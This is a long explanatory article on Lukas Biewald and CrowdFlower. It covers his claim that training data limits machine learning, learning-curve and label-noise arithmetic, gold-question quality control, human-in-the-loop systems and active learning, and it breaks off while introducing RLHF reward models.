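# Lukas Biewald's case for human-in-the-loop machine learning at CrowdFlower

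## Biewald, CrowdFlower and the claim that training data limits machine learning

Lukas Biewald is an American entrepreneur who co-founded CrowdFlower, a San Francisco company that paid large numbers of people online to label data for machine learning. Its customers mostly used supervised learning, in which a model learns to predict answers from examples people have already answered. To build a spam filter, for instance, people read several thousand emails and mark each one "spam" or "not spam". Those marks are the labels, and the marked emails are the training data. A learning algorithm then adjusts the model until its predictions match the labels. The goal is for the model to also make correct predictions about emails nobody has read.

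Biewald ran into the shortage of labeled data while working on search engines. He joined Yahoo in 2004 to work on ranking search results, then moved to Powerset, a search startup that Microsoft later bought. At Powerset he needed a million judgments of whether a search result was good or bad. He recalled in Mitra's interview *Crowdsourcing Repetitive Tasks* (2011) that he put the task online at five cents a judgment and got a large part of it done overnight.

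Some sources date CrowdFlower to 2007 and others to 2009. Biewald and Chris Van Pelt, a colleague at Powerset, left to start the company around the end of 2007, according to the second part of Mitra's interview. By March 2008 it had clients under the name Dolores Labs, and Boing Boing (2008) listed some of its projects. It launched publicly as CrowdFlower in 2009 at the TechCrunch50 conference, where VentureBeat covered it. In April 2018, CrowdFlower (2018) announced that it was renaming itself Figure Eight. Appen (2019), an Australian data company, reports that it completed its purchase of Figure Eight on April 2, 2019. The terms were $175 million up front and up to $125 million more depending on that year's performance, according to Orrick (2019), the law firm that advised the seller. The often-quoted price of $300 million is therefore the maximum.

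### The argument for data over algorithms

Companies paid people to improve algorithms when, in Biewald's experience, collecting more training examples would have helped more. He gave several reasons for this view over the years, some stronger than others.

One piece of Biewald's evidence was how large technology companies behave. In *Human-in-the-Loop is the Future of Machine Learning* (January 2016), he pointed out that IBM, Facebook, Google and Microsoft had all released machine learning algorithms for free in the previous year. He argued that Google could give away TensorFlow, its software for building models, because its "secret sauce" was data: its search engine learns from a trillion or so searches a year, which no rival could copy. This is a reasonable inference, since firms tend to guard what is scarce. But Google's users produce that data for free by searching, and no labeling company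 could have sold it to a competitor. The example is therefore good evidence that data confers an advantage, but rather weak evidence that purchased labels do.

He also argued that researchers study whatever they happen to have data for. In *Massive Multiplayer Human Computation for Fun, Money, and Survival*, Biewald (2011) used the example of the Brown Corpus, a collection of text from the 1960s that was the basis for thousands of linguistics studies. Graduate students planned their research around it because it existed. In the interview *Off the Charts* (2017), he gave a similar example from machine translation. Developers had long depended on one large body of European Union records, in which "plant" tends to mean a factory, and a system trained on them could not learn the other meaning. Google did much better by gathering text from the whole web. The improvement again came from data that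 somebody found, but the example does show how a narrow dataset can hold a field back.

Biewald made the claim most strongly in Kruse's interview *Lukas Biewald, Founder of CrowdFlower* (2017). He said that with good training data you can almost always build a useful model, and that without it there is very little you can do. The claim depends on how accurate a model must be to be useful. He also said that a model with 80 or 85% accuracy is often really easy to build, while one with 100% accuracy is often impossible. A reader commenting on the 2016 article objected that in many real datasets the inputs do not contain enough information about the answer to support more than 80% accuracy, and that a model pushed further will just memorize its examples.

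A cheap test had convinced Biewald himself. At Powerset he wanted to know how the company's search results compared with Yahoo's and Google's, and he expected to need a team judging results every day for months. Instead he posted the comparison on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. He put in about $50, set no quality controls and let it run overnight. Biewald wrote that the answers were noisy but he could still find meaningful differences between the search engines. That is believable, partly because comparing three search engines means averaging many judgments, and random mistakes largely cancel out in an average. At five cents each, $50 buys a thousand judgments, and the million he wanted for training a ranking model would have cost $50,000.

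In 2017 CrowdFlower sought wider support for its claim by surveying nearly 200 data scientists, and it announced the results in *Training Data And Ethical Issues Surrounding Artificial Intelligence Top of Mind* (2017). Respondents named the lack of high-quality training data as the biggest reason AI systems fail. They reported spending twice as much time cleaning, labeling and categorizing data as creating algorithms, and said they would rather break a leg than delete their training data. CrowdFlower sold the remedy for the problem its survey reported, and it chose which answers to publicize. Also, data scientists can spend most of their week on data preparation even if something else limits their results.

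Others in the field said similar things. Warden (2018), in *Why you need to improve your training data*, wrote that everyone he knew who used deep learning in a real application worried mostly about training data, while academic papers were almost entirely about models. He was writing up a talk he gave at Train AI, CrowdFlower's own conference. *Data Excellence for AI*, a paper on Google's research site with no such connection, similarly argues that researchers compete to improve models on fixed datasets and rarely try to improve the datasets. Both support the view that the field neglected data. Whether more data beats a better algorithm is a separate question that requires quantitative evidence.

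### The first 2015 chart: twice the data, half the error

Biewald presented figures on this in October 2015 at the Rich Data Summit, a conference CrowdFlower hosted in San Francisco. BigDATAwire's *Avoiding the Pitfalls of Bigger Data at the Human-Machine Interface* (2015) describes two charts. In the first, an algorithm's error rate halved every time the dataset doubled, from 20% at 10,000 examples to 5% at 40,000. The error rate was therefore proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of examples.

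Researchers call such a relationship a learning curve, and they usually describe it with a power law:

error = a × n^(−β)

Here a is a constant that depends on the problem, and β sets how steeply the error falls as the data grows. Each doubling of the data multiplies the error by 2^(−β). Biewald's chart has β = 1.

Two years later Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, measured β for several tasks at Baidu, the Chinese search company. They trained models on subsets of each training set, starting with a tiny fraction of the data and roughly doubling it each time, and searched for the best model size at each step. The experiments took about 50 years of GPU time. Error followed a power law in every domain, but a much shallower one than Biewald's. A later plant-recognition study, *Investigating classification learning curves for automatically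 generated and labelled plant images* (2022), found a steeper curve, but its β was still well below 1. The last two columns of the table are calculated from each measured β and Biewald's starting point of 20% error at 10,000 examples. ImageNet is a standard collection of labeled photographs. A "first guess" error means the model's top answer is wrong, and a "five guesses" error means the right answer is not in its top five.

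| Task | Source | β | Error cut per doubling | Error at 40,000 examples | Data needed to reach 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biewald's chart | BigDATAwire | 1 | 50% | 5% | 4 times |
| Plant images | *Investigating classification learning curves for automatically generated and labelled plant images* | 0.62 | 35% | 8.5% | 9 times |
| ImageNet, five guesses | Hestness and colleagues | 0.488 | 29% | 10% | 17 times |
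| ImageNet, first guess | Hestness and colleagues | 0.309 | 19% | 13% | 89 times |
| Speech recognition | Hestness and colleagues | 0.299 | 19% | 13% | about 100 times |
| Translation | Hestness and colleagues | 0.128 | 8% | 17% | about 50,000 times |

The final column is arithmetic that optimistically assumes the curve never flattens. Real curves eventually do, and they are also flat at the start. With fewer than about 25 images per category, the ImageNet models did no better than guessing.

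A learning curve as steep as Biewald's could be real for some problems. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (Novikov, 2026) gives the theoretical exponent as 1/2 in general and 1 only if some rule exists that makes no errors. Such a rule would exist for spam that always contains the same telltale phrase, but not for sarcasm in product reviews, since people disagree about what is sarcastic.

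Novikov also has a simple model of why the shape varies so much. It assumes a learner that masters each kind of case the first time it sees one and makes errors only on kinds it has never seen. If all kinds are equally common, error falls exponentially, which is faster even than Biewald's chart: 20% at 10,000 examples would become 0.16% at 40,000. If a few kinds are common and a long tail of others is rare, error follows a power law with exponent a/(a+1), which is always below 1, where a describes how quickly the frequencies drop off. Novikov acknowledges that the model leaves out generalization, so a learner that can work out a rare case from common ones would do better than the model predicts. Still, it fits the kind of work CrowdFlower's customers had, because most support tickets are routine but unusual ones keep arriving.

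*LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025) presents learning curves for 28 learning methods on 265 tabular datasets, the kind businesses keep. About 14% of the curves departed significantly from steady improvement with diminishing returns, and in some the error rose as data was added. The share was about 1.5% for decision trees but about 28% for multilayer perceptrons, a basic kind of neural network.

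BigDATAwire described the chart without naming the dataset or the algorithm, so the chart may well be accurate for some easy, clean problem. But it was far too optimistic as a guide for a customer deciding how many labels to buy. Biewald conceded part of this at the same event, saying that more training data has diminishing returns at some point.

The curve's steepness also bears on Biewald's claim, made alongside the chart, that more data can be just as effective as the most powerful algorithm. Hestness and colleagues found that better architectures and training methods lowered the whole curve without making it steeper, so we can work out how much extra data would match the gain from a better algorithm. In one of their language models, switching to a different training method, Adam, cut the loss (their measure of prediction error) by about 5%. Because that model's curve is shallow, matching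 the gain would take roughly 70% more text. A 5% cut would take about 18% more images on ImageNet's curve and about 5% more examples on Biewald's. Adding data therefore looks more worthwhile where the curve is steep, and Biewald's was unusually steep.

### The second chart: what label errors cost

The other chart showed the effect of cleaning the dataset without changing its size. Biewald called the improvement "eerily similar" to doubling the data, and said cleaning was worth two or even four times as much data. This claim is more defensible, and a standard idealized calculation shows when it would be true.

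Suppose each yes-or-no label has the same chance e of being wrong. If 60% of emails containing the word "prize" are spam, against 40% of emails without it, a filter has to detect a gap of 20 percentage points. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, the share labeled spam becomes 0.60 × 0.75 + 0.40 × 0.25 = 55% among the "prize" emails and 45% among the others, which halves the gap to 10 points. In general, label errors multiply the gap by (1 − 2e).

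The random scatter in the estimates has hardly changed, though, and scatter shrinks only with the square root of the number of examples. To see a gap half as wide equally clearly, you need four times as many emails. The general rule is

data needed = (data needed with perfect labels) / (1 − 2e)²

With 5% of labels wrong, the penalty is a factor of about 1.2. At 15% it is 2, at 25% it is 4, and at 40% it is 25. At 50% the labels are no better than coin flips, and no amount of data will help.

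Biewald's "twice" and "four times" therefore correspond to datasets with 15% and 25% of their labels wrong. Those error rates are plausible for unchecked crowd work but too pessimistic for a carefully built dataset. The plant-image study cites an estimate that 5% of the images in early versions of ImageNet had wrong labels. By this formula, correcting all of them would help only as much as adding about 23% more data.

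The method of cleaning labels also matters. The obvious method is to have three people label each example and take the majority. If each errs 25% of the time, the majority errs about 16% of the time, and the data penalty falls from 4 to about 2.1. But each example now needs three judgments, so the total rises to about 6.3, compared with 4 for single labels on more examples. If unlabeled examples are plentiful, the formula therefore implies that labeling more of them once is better than relabeling the same ones. Cleaning is more efficient when it removes careless labelers before they have done much work, as CrowdFlower's hidden test questions were meant to do.

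This calculation assumes that errors are random, equally common in both directions and unrelated to the example. People's labeling errors don't follow that pattern. If most labelers think newsletters are spam, the model will learn to classify them that way, and another 100,000 labels from the same people will only reinforce the mistake. The formula understates the value of cleaning labels in such cases, because no amount of data makes up for the error. Hestness and colleagues likewise list mislabeled examples among the likely causes of the error that remains when a learning curve stops improving. The calculation also leaves out the labels used for testing, where mistakes distort the measured accuracy however well the model has learned.

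### What happened to the claim

In *Starting a Second Machine Learning Tools Company, Ten Years Later* (2019), Biewald gave up part of the claim that training data limits machine learning. He wrote that one of CrowdFlower's core doctrines, his "strong bias" that algorithms don't matter, had turned out to be wrong. For years people had promised him breakthrough algorithms that came to nothing. In 2012 he heard that neural networks were winning competitions on Kaggle, a site for machine learning contests, and within a couple of years these networks were working on problems where machine learning had never worked before.

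CrowdFlower benefited when progress in algorithms increased the demand for data, though Biewald's doctrine had wrongly treated algorithms and data as rivals. The new algorithms could make use of far more labeled pictures than the old ones. Image labeling jobs on the platform grew rapidly in 2013 and 2014, and by mid-2017 more than half of its new customers wanted images or video labeled, as Biewald told Kruse.

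Biewald's claim about labels stayed accurate a little longer. In the same 2017 interview, he said that a company without labels could either get some or use methods that learn from unlabeled or partly labeled data. He found the second option interesting but "really, really tough", and said very few companies could deploy it. That was a fair description in the summer of 2017, but it was out of date within a year.

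Pretraining overtook this claim. A model is trained on a large body of ordinary text to predict each next word. The right answer is already in the text, so nobody has to label anything. To predict well, the model has to learn grammar, many facts and some sense of what a passage is about. Developers can then train it further on a small labeled set for a particular task. In January 2018 Jeremy Howard and Sebastian Ruder published a version of this method called ULMFiT. With only 100 labeled film reviews, their pretrained model matched one trained from scratch on ten times as many. When it was also trained on unlabeled film reviews, it matched one trained from scratch on a hundred times as many labeled reviews. By 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3 could handle many tasks from a written instruction and a few examples, with no further training.

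The Baidu measurements help explain why unlabeled text made such a difference. Language models had the shallowest curves. For models that predict words, β was around 0.066, so doubling the text cut the loss by only about 4%. Hestness and colleagues concluded that such models would need significantly more data to improve much. On that curve, a ten-thousandfold increase in text cuts the loss by about 45%. Developers could collect that much more text from the web, whereas nobody could buy ten thousand times as many labels at five cents each.

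Biewald told Kruse that a customer would send CrowdFlower 10,000 to 100,000 support tickets to label by priority before the customer had a model. Today a company can describe its categories to a general-purpose model in a paragraph, and it mainly needs labels to check the results. Developers also still use human judgment in training, by having people rate pretrained models' answers.

Biewald's second chart has held up better than his first. *s1: Simple test-time scaling*, a 2025 paper by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues, compared the effects of data quality and quantity. They gathered 59,000 questions with worked reasoning, selected 1,000 for quality, difficulty and variety, and trained the same pretrained model on different subsets. On the 2024 AIME, an American high school mathematics contest, the model solved 50% of the problems when trained on the selected 1,000, 36.7% with a random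 1,000, and 53.3% with all 59,000. The contest has only 30 problems, so the selected set trailed the full set by one problem and beat the random set by four. On a larger test of 500 problems, the model scored 93.0% with the selected set, 90.6% with the random set and 92.8% with the full set. The selected 1,000 did about as well as a set 59 times as large, a much bigger gain from selection than the two to four times Biewald had claimed for cleaning. However, the worked reasoning came from one of Google's Gemini models, not from paid labelers.

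## How CrowdFlower checked the work of an anonymous crowd

Clean labels can help as much as a lot of extra data, but CrowdFlower had to get them from strangers it paid by the task. Some cheated by answering as fast as they could without reading. Others read every item but misunderstood what the customer wanted, and even good labelers were sometimes careless. Checking every answer by hand would have meant labeling everything twice.

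A good reputation doesn't guarantee that a labeler works carefully. For *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026), a study of political opinion on Reddit, researchers accepted only Mechanical Turk labelers with at least 1,000 completed tasks and an approval rate of 98% or more. Several of the most prolific still labeled posts without reading them. The researchers believe cheaters keep their high ratings because many customers avoid rejecting bad work for fear of bad reviews.

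### Gold questions

CrowdFlower's main tool was the gold question, a task with a known answer that it mixed in with the real ones. Oleson, Sorokin and colleagues (2011), in *Programmatic Gold*, described the procedure, and Biewald was a co-author. A new labeler first answered gold questions until four were right. Real tasks followed, with more gold questions hidden among them. Labelers who missed one got feedback, and they could contest the question if they thought the answer key was wrong. That mattered because a mistake in the key penalizes the people who read most carefully. Once a labeler had seen four gold questions, CrowdFlower calculated

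accuracy = 1 − (gold questions missed / gold questions shown)

Labelers whose accuracy was getting low received a warning. CrowdFlower removed those who fell below a threshold, which was 70% in the paper.

Four questions are too few to identify a guesser. Someone who flips a coin on yes-or-no questions will get four right after about eight questions on average, so the training round hardly delays them. After four gold questions, they have a 31% chance of having at least three right, which keeps them above 70%. After 20, they have only about a 6% chance of having the necessary 14 right, but if one item in five is gold, they have already labeled 80 real items. A small sample can also make a good labeler look bad. Someone who is right 90% of the time has about a 5% chance of missing at least two of the first four and falling below 70%.

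Adding gold questions helps less when labelers do just enough to pass. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, modeled a labeler who chooses how hard to work and earns a bonus for passing. If effort were fixed, the random variation in who passes would shrink exponentially with the number of gold questions, n. But a more precise test lets labelers safely reduce their effort until they are just above the pass mark, where luck still affects who passes. The variation then shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), so going from 20 gold questions to 80 cuts it by a factor of about 2.4.

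The main alternative, majority voting, triples the work when three people label each item, whereas one gold question for every four real items adds only 25%. The majority can also be wrong. Le, Edmonds and colleagues (2010) pointed out in *Ensuring quality in crowdsourced search relevance evaluation* that labelers may agree because they share a cultural bias, read an ambiguous question the same way or collude, rather than because they are right.

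A customer could also estimate each labeler's accuracy after the job. In a standard method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979, a program takes provisional answers from the votes and uses them to estimate how often each labeler errs. It then recounts the votes, giving more weight to reliable labelers, and repeats both steps until the answers stop changing. Le and colleagues cite a movie-rating task in which weighting labelers by their error rates on gold questions raised accuracy from 95% to 99.8%. But this weighting happens after the labelers have finished, too late to explain the task to honest labelers who misunderstood it.

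Labelers answered CrowdFlower's gold questions during the job, so the questions could teach them as well as screen them. Later researchers extended this teaching by openly showing labelers the gold answers. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* reports a 7% improvement in the accuracy of boxes labelers drew around objects in pictures.

### What labelers learned from the gold questions

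Labelers also learn from gold questions which answer is usually right. Le and colleagues, including Biewald, tested how much this matters. They had 255 labelers on Mechanical Turk sort an online retailer's search results into "Matching", "Not Matching", "Off Topic" and "Spam". For the search "iphone", a phone was "Matching" and a phone case was "Not Matching". CrowdFlower randomly assigned labelers to one of five versions of the job, which differed only in the mix of answers to the gold questions. Labelers trained on 20 items, then got five gold questions with every 20 real ones. Each result received five judgments from labelers who had kept their accuracy up, and the majority determined its category.

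The retailer's experts had already judged the test set, and 82.67% of it was "Not Matching". In the table, precision is the share of results labeled "Not Matching" that really were.

| Gold questions that were "Not Matching" | Gold questions that were "Matching" | Average accuracy of individual labelers | Precision of the majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 72.7% | 69.0% | 92.1% |
| 23.3% | 58% | 70.8% | 93.2% |
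| 47.3% | 45.3% | 74.9% | 93.6% |
| 56% | 34.7% | 76.3% | 93.2% |
| 84% | 12.7% | 79.0% | 91.2% |

Individual labelers were most accurate when the gold questions resembled the test set, as in the bottom row. But the majority vote was most accurate with the most even mix of gold questions, at 87.67% compared with 85% in the bottom row.

A majority vote corrects scattered errors but not shared ones, which explains these results. When five answers in six are "Not Matching", labelers who come to expect that answer are right more often but overlook exceptions. Labelers trained on the same gold questions share this expectation, so the majority makes the same mistake. With the even mix, individuals made more errors, but other labelers outvoted them more often.

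The published figures support this explanation. The percentages fit a test set of 600 results, of which 496 were "Not Matching". The majority vote was right on about 456 of those with either mix. Of the other 104, it was right on about 70 with the even mix but only about 53 with the mix that matched the test set.

A lopsided mix of gold questions also lets cheaters pass. Someone who answered "Not Matching" every time would score 84% on the mix in the bottom row, above a 70% threshold, but only 47% on the even mix. The same strategy would be 82.67% accurate on the test set, so a majority vote with 85% accuracy is only slightly better.

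Only 25 labelers passed the training round with the even mix and 17 with the matching one, so differences between the two groups could account for some of the gap. But the case for an even mix doesn't depend on that gap, because labelers shouldn't be able to pass by giving the same answer every time.

### Gold questions made by a program

An even mix requires many gold questions with rare answers, and these take time to write by hand. Gold questions also become less effective with reuse, because labelers who return to a job can learn the answers. Le and colleagues had run similar tasks many times over the previous year, and they used new gold questions for their experiment.

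Oleson and colleagues proposed to solve this by having a program generate the questions. The program starts with a record known to be correct, such as one for Gramercy Tavern, a New York restaurant, and introduces an error. CrowdFlower knows the right answer without asking anyone because the program made the change. The program can produce far more questions than a person could write, and it can target mistakes that labelers often make.

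Oleson and colleagues presented the method as a way to reduce manual work and improve quality. The labor savings are easy to see, but a gain in quality is harder to confirm. If a spot check of 100 labels finds 92% correct, the margin of error is about 5 points either way, so a customer would have to check far more labels to detect an improvement of two or three points.

### Tasks without definite answers

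Oleson and colleagues acknowledged that their method needs tasks with definite answers and fails on highly subjective ones. Suppose 60% of careful readers find a product review sarcastic. A gold question with "sarcastic" as its answer would count the other 40% as wrong, and enough such questions would remove them. The customer might then mistake the remaining labelers' agreement for quality.

Researchers now get around this by using only the easy cases as gold. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), a study of subjective labeling, took four test questions from items on which earlier labelers had agreed very strongly. For a task comparing two chatbot answers, Liu and colleagues used a model to find pairs in which one answer was clearly better. They tried these questions on 90 labelers from Prolific, a site that recruits people for studies, and compared them with explicit instructions such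 as "Please select the first option". Failing the realistic questions predicted poor work on the other items better than failing the instructions did, probably because instructions are easy to spot.

Such questions can show that a labeler is paying attention, but not whether the labeler has good judgment on the disputed items, which are often the ones the customer most needs people for.

### Labelers who use language models

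A labeler who pastes each task into a language model will pass the gold questions if the model is good at the task. When the task has a definite answer, the customer still gets correct labels, but pays a person for something a model could have supplied directly. The damage is worse when the customer wants people's own opinions, and gold questions work least well for those tasks.

How common this is depends heavily on where the labelers are recruited. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey on two platforms in the summer of 2025. They flagged people who admitted using a model or whose copying and pasting suggested it, which was 8% of 50 people on Prolific and 83.7% of 49 on Mechanical Turk. They had no proof in individual cases, and about 41% of the Mechanical Turk group had closely related internet addresses, so some may have been working together.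 The survey also asked for written answers, which give people more reason to use a model than choosing between labels does.

Questions with known answers still caught some of these people. Only 67.4% of the suspected model users answered the survey's multiple-choice comprehension question correctly, compared with 90.9% of the others, even though ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all got it right when Xu and Malkin tried them. The suspected users probably used a model for the written answers and clicked through the rest carelessly. Such questions would not catch a labeler who gave a model the whole task.

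Unusually fast work is a less dependable warning sign. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from crowds. Of those 100, 44 had noticed labelers using language models, and 28 of the 44 considered speed a sign of it. But the people Xu and Malkin suspected of using language models were, if anything, slower, with a median time of about ten minutes compared with six for the others.

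Copying from a model is harder to detect in multiple-choice labels because there is no writing to examine. Agreement between labelers doesn't help much either, since people who copy the same model agree with each other. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* that the customer also have a model label the items. Their method takes items that the model labeled the same way and checks whether two labelers' answers match more often on the same item than across different items. People who only copy the model match about equally often in both cases and score near zero, while people who notice something the model missed score higher.

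To test this, Zhang and colleagues replaced some of the labelers in real datasets with simulated cheaters. On comparisons of chatbot answers, their method scored a genuine labeler above a cheater about 85% of the time, while the older methods did so at most 70% of the time. On labeling toxic comments, the advantage was much smaller, 91% against 89%. The method works best if the customer uses the same model as the cheaters, but the customer would have to guess which model that is.

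Customers combine several imperfect checks. In *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026), researchers had people label posts about well-being. They banned AI, blocked known browser agents and discarded labels from anyone caught copying the text. They also put three attention checks in every 30 posts and excluded people who failed two. The attention checks stated which label to choose, so a language model could pass them easily.

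Companies that supply training data to AI developers have the same problem. Futurism, citing internal documents that Inc. magazine obtained, reported that a Scale AI project for Google took in gibberish and GPT-generated text between March 2023 and April 2024. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, found that contractors on OpenAI projects were fired for using AI. Mercor, one of their employers, said it removes people as soon as it confirms they have done this.

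The contractors who check other contractors' work on these projects must do it by eye. Under their instructions, they can't use AI detection tools, which are considered unreliable, and must "judge the overall pattern, not one clue". They also can't tell a labeler why they suspect AI use, because that would make it easier to hide. CrowdFlower could give feedback on every missed gold question, since a labeler who learned from it gave better answers. Another contractor told Cox that they picked chatbot answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one. Hidden comparisons with one clearly better answer, like those Liu and colleagues tested, would catch that.

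## How models and people shared the work, and what human feedback changed

CrowdFlower's customers used checked labels first to train a model, and then to settle cases where the model had low confidence. Biewald called this human-in-the-loop machine learning. In the example he gave Kruse, a company has people label its first 10,000 to 100,000 support tickets, following the company's rules about what counts as spam or a safety issue, and trains a model on their answers. For each new ticket, the model produces an answer and a confidence score, which estimates how likely the answer is to be right. If the score is above a threshold, the company uses the model's answer. Otherwise, a person labels the ticket, and the company uses that label and adds it to the training data for the next version of the model.

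In his January 2016 article, Biewald described a cash machine that reads handwritten checks. When the handwriting is too loopy to read, the machine asks the customer to type in the amount. The bank's label therefore comes from someone who knows the right answer and cares about it, while CrowdFlower could not count on both from an anonymous labeler.

CrowdFlower turned the idea into a product, CrowdFlower AI, in October 2015. BigDATAwire reported that customers chose a model from Google, IBM Watson or MetaMind, and the software sent the items the model handled badly to CrowdFlower's labelers. Some customers had already built such systems. O'Reilly's *Real-World Active Learning* describes a team at GoDaddy, a web services company, that matched duplicate business listings. The team's software could match "Joe's Pizza" with "Joe's Pizzas", but people on CrowdFlower decided whether "Joe's Pizza"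 and "Joe's Italian" were the same restaurant.

Suppose the model handles 80% of the tickets and gets 98% of those right, while people handle the other 20% and get 95% right. The overall accuracy is

0.80 × 0.98 + 0.20 × 0.95 = 97.4%

The combined accuracy of 97.4% is close to the 98 or 99% Biewald thought businesses needed, with people doing a fifth of the work. But 1.6 of the 2.6 points of error come from tickets the model was confident about, which nobody checks, so even perfect labelers would only raise overall accuracy to 98.4%. The 95% accuracy for people may also be too high, because tickets that confuse a model often confuse people too. If people got only 80% of them right, overall accuracy would fall to 94.4%.

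People often guess when they don't know. Panos Ipeirotis, a crowdsourcing researcher at New York University, told O'Reilly that he once asked labelers for the name of Neil Armstrong's wife. Some picked "Laika", the dog the Soviet Union sent into space, even though "I do not know" was one of the choices.

The right threshold depends on what a mistake costs. Biewald told Kruse that 95% confidence might be enough for a company tracking what people say about its brand, but a ticket with any chance of being a safety issue should go to the top of the queue. If a person's answer costs h, a wrong answer costs C, and people are always right, then it pays to ask a person whenever

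(1 − confidence) × C > h

If a label costs ten cents and a mistake costs $2, the confidence threshold is 95%. If a mistake costs $10,000, the threshold is 99.999%, and no confidence score is reliable to that many digits, so Biewald's cruder rule for safety issues is sensible.

### When the model is confident and wrong

Biewald later made a cost argument for keeping people in the loop in an interview with Moehring (2022), *Shaping the Future of AI Through Entrepreneurship With Lukas Biewald*. He said a model with 60% accuracy could save a business 60% of the cost of a process, provided the business knows which 60% of the answers are right. That condition is demanding, and accuracy alone doesn't meet it. If a model that gets 60% of tickets right gives scores near 100% to its right answers and near 0% to its wrong ones, the company can automate 60% of the work, but if an equally accurate model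 gives every ticket a score of 60%, the company can't safely automate any of it.

Researchers call a model's scores calibrated if they match its results, so that 90% of the answers scored at 90% are right. A model that is right 60% of the time and scores every answer at 60% is perfectly calibrated, but its scores are useless here. The loop needs calibrated scores that also separate right answers from wrong ones.

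Neural networks are often poorly calibrated. Chuan Guo and colleagues showed in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) that the networks of the time were more accurate than older ones but much too confident. Dividing a network's raw outputs by a single number, chosen using labeled examples held back from training, helped a great deal. But this correction is only dependable for inputs that resemble those examples.

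Biewald gave Moehring an example of how a model can fail on inputs unlike its training data. He described work with John Deere on a sprayer that tells weeds from lettuce and sprays only the weeds. If its training pictures include no snow and one day it snows, the model might spray the whole field and destroy the crop, while a person would probably stop and say they couldn't see the weeds.

A low confidence score would prevent this, but the score may well be high, because it depends on how far a picture is from the model's boundary between "weed" and "lettuce". A picture unlike anything in the training data can be far from that boundary. Matthias Hein and colleagues proved in 2019 that a common type of neural network gives confidence scores close to 100% for inputs far enough from the training data in almost any direction.

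Retraining doesn't fix the problem either, because no one labels the snow pictures when the model is confident about them. Having people also check a random sample of the confident answers catches common mistakes but not rare ones. If it snows one day a year, a random sample of 500 pictures will include only one or two with snow.

### Choosing what to label

The loop also affects what the model learns. Biewald wrote in 2016 that the cases a model finds hard are the best ones to train it on. Active learning means choosing examples for their likely effect on the model. O'Reilly lists four rules Biewald gave for it.

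Biewald's main rule was to label the items the model is least certain about. A spam filter learns little from another email with "Viagra" in the subject line, but more from one in which a longtime correspondent uses the word. He also advised training several models and labeling the items on which they disagree, and favoring unusual items, since they are likely to change the model more than near-copies of its training data. Because these three rules all tend to select oddities, his last rule was to favor items that resemble many others in the data. The model may be very uncertain about a support ticket in an invented language, but labeling it helps with almost no other tickets, whereas a ticket that could be either a refund request or a billing error may resemble thousands of others.

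Biewald had learned about unusual items at Yahoo, where his team wanted to find the ten best results among millions of pages. Almost every page in a random sample would have been irrelevant, so the team labeled only results that the existing algorithm had ranked highly. The new model's training data therefore lacked most kinds of bad page, and the model put pages in the top ten that didn't belong in the top thousand. For example, a page that repeated "energy savings" a thousand times could look highly relevant. The team labeled the pages that confused the model, retrained it and repeated the process, and the rankings improved dramatically.

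For a talk in February 2014, Biewald used a simpler demonstration, in which a model sorted articles into baseball and hockey. With 20 labels chosen by active learning, it reached about 80% accuracy, the same as with 40 random ones. He told Lorica (2017), in *Data preparation in the age of deep learning*, that some companies were spending millions of dollars on training data, and halving the labels would matter a great deal to them. In this demonstration, though, active learning saved only 20 labels, or one dollar at five cents each. Measuring 80% accuracy to within 5 points takes about 250 random labels, so testing the model would have cost far more than active learning saved. Baseball and hockey are also easy to tell apart, and the two categories leave little room for the odd cases that make real data difficult.

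Later studies often found smaller gains or none. In *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning* (2019), David Lowell, Zachary Lipton and Byron Wallace found that active learning beat random selection on some text tasks and models but not others. A customer can't easily tell in advance whether it will help. Examples chosen for one model were also sometimes worse than random ones for training its replacement. This is a serious drawback because companies usually keep their data longer than their models.

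Siddharth Karamcheti and colleagues found one reason for such failures in *Mind Your Outliers!* (2021). They tested active learning on questions about pictures, using five models and four datasets, and it did no better than random selection. The methods kept choosing questions the models couldn't learn to answer, such as ones requiring outside knowledge. When the researchers removed these questions, active learning worked better. Biewald had warned against this problem in his rule about dense regions, but it is hard to tell from a model's uncertainty whether one more label would help.

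Pretraining seems to make active learning more useful. Alex Tamkin and colleagues reported in 2022 that pretrained models needed up to five times fewer labels when trained on examples they were uncertain about, while models without pretraining gained nothing or did worse. A pretrained model has already learned general features of text or images, so its uncertainty more often reflects a real ambiguity in the task.

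In August 2025, Markus Krause and Nancy Chang of Google described an even larger reduction in the labeling needed to detect ads that break its policies. A language model first labeled the ads, and experts then judged pairs of very similar ads that it had labeled differently. Models trained on fewer than 500 expert labels agreed with experts at least as well as models trained on 100,000 crowd labels, and in one case 65% better. But the small set was both better chosen and labeled by experts, so some of the gain came from better labels.

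### Learning from preferences

Biewald's rules assume that each item has a right label. Many requests to a chatbot have no single right answer, and Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that nobody can write down precisely what makes one response better than another. Developers therefore have people compare responses and use their preferences in place of a definition, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

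Training with human feedback starts from a pretrained language model, which contains a lot of knowledge but doesn't reliably follow instructions. In April 2023 Biewald discussed the method on his podcast, Gradient Dissent, with Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere. According to the Weights & Biases transcript, *Aidan Gomez*, changing one word in a request could determine whether such a model did what the user wanted. Biewald asked what human feedback did to the model, how to measure the effect and what it cost, but gave no opinion of the method. Gomez explained that people first write examples of requests with good responses, and the model trains on them. This step is ordinary supervised learning, except that people write the answers instead of choosing a label.

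The model then produces two answers to the same request, A and B, and a person picks the better one. From many such choices, developers train a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score r. The scores predict people's choices by the formula

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

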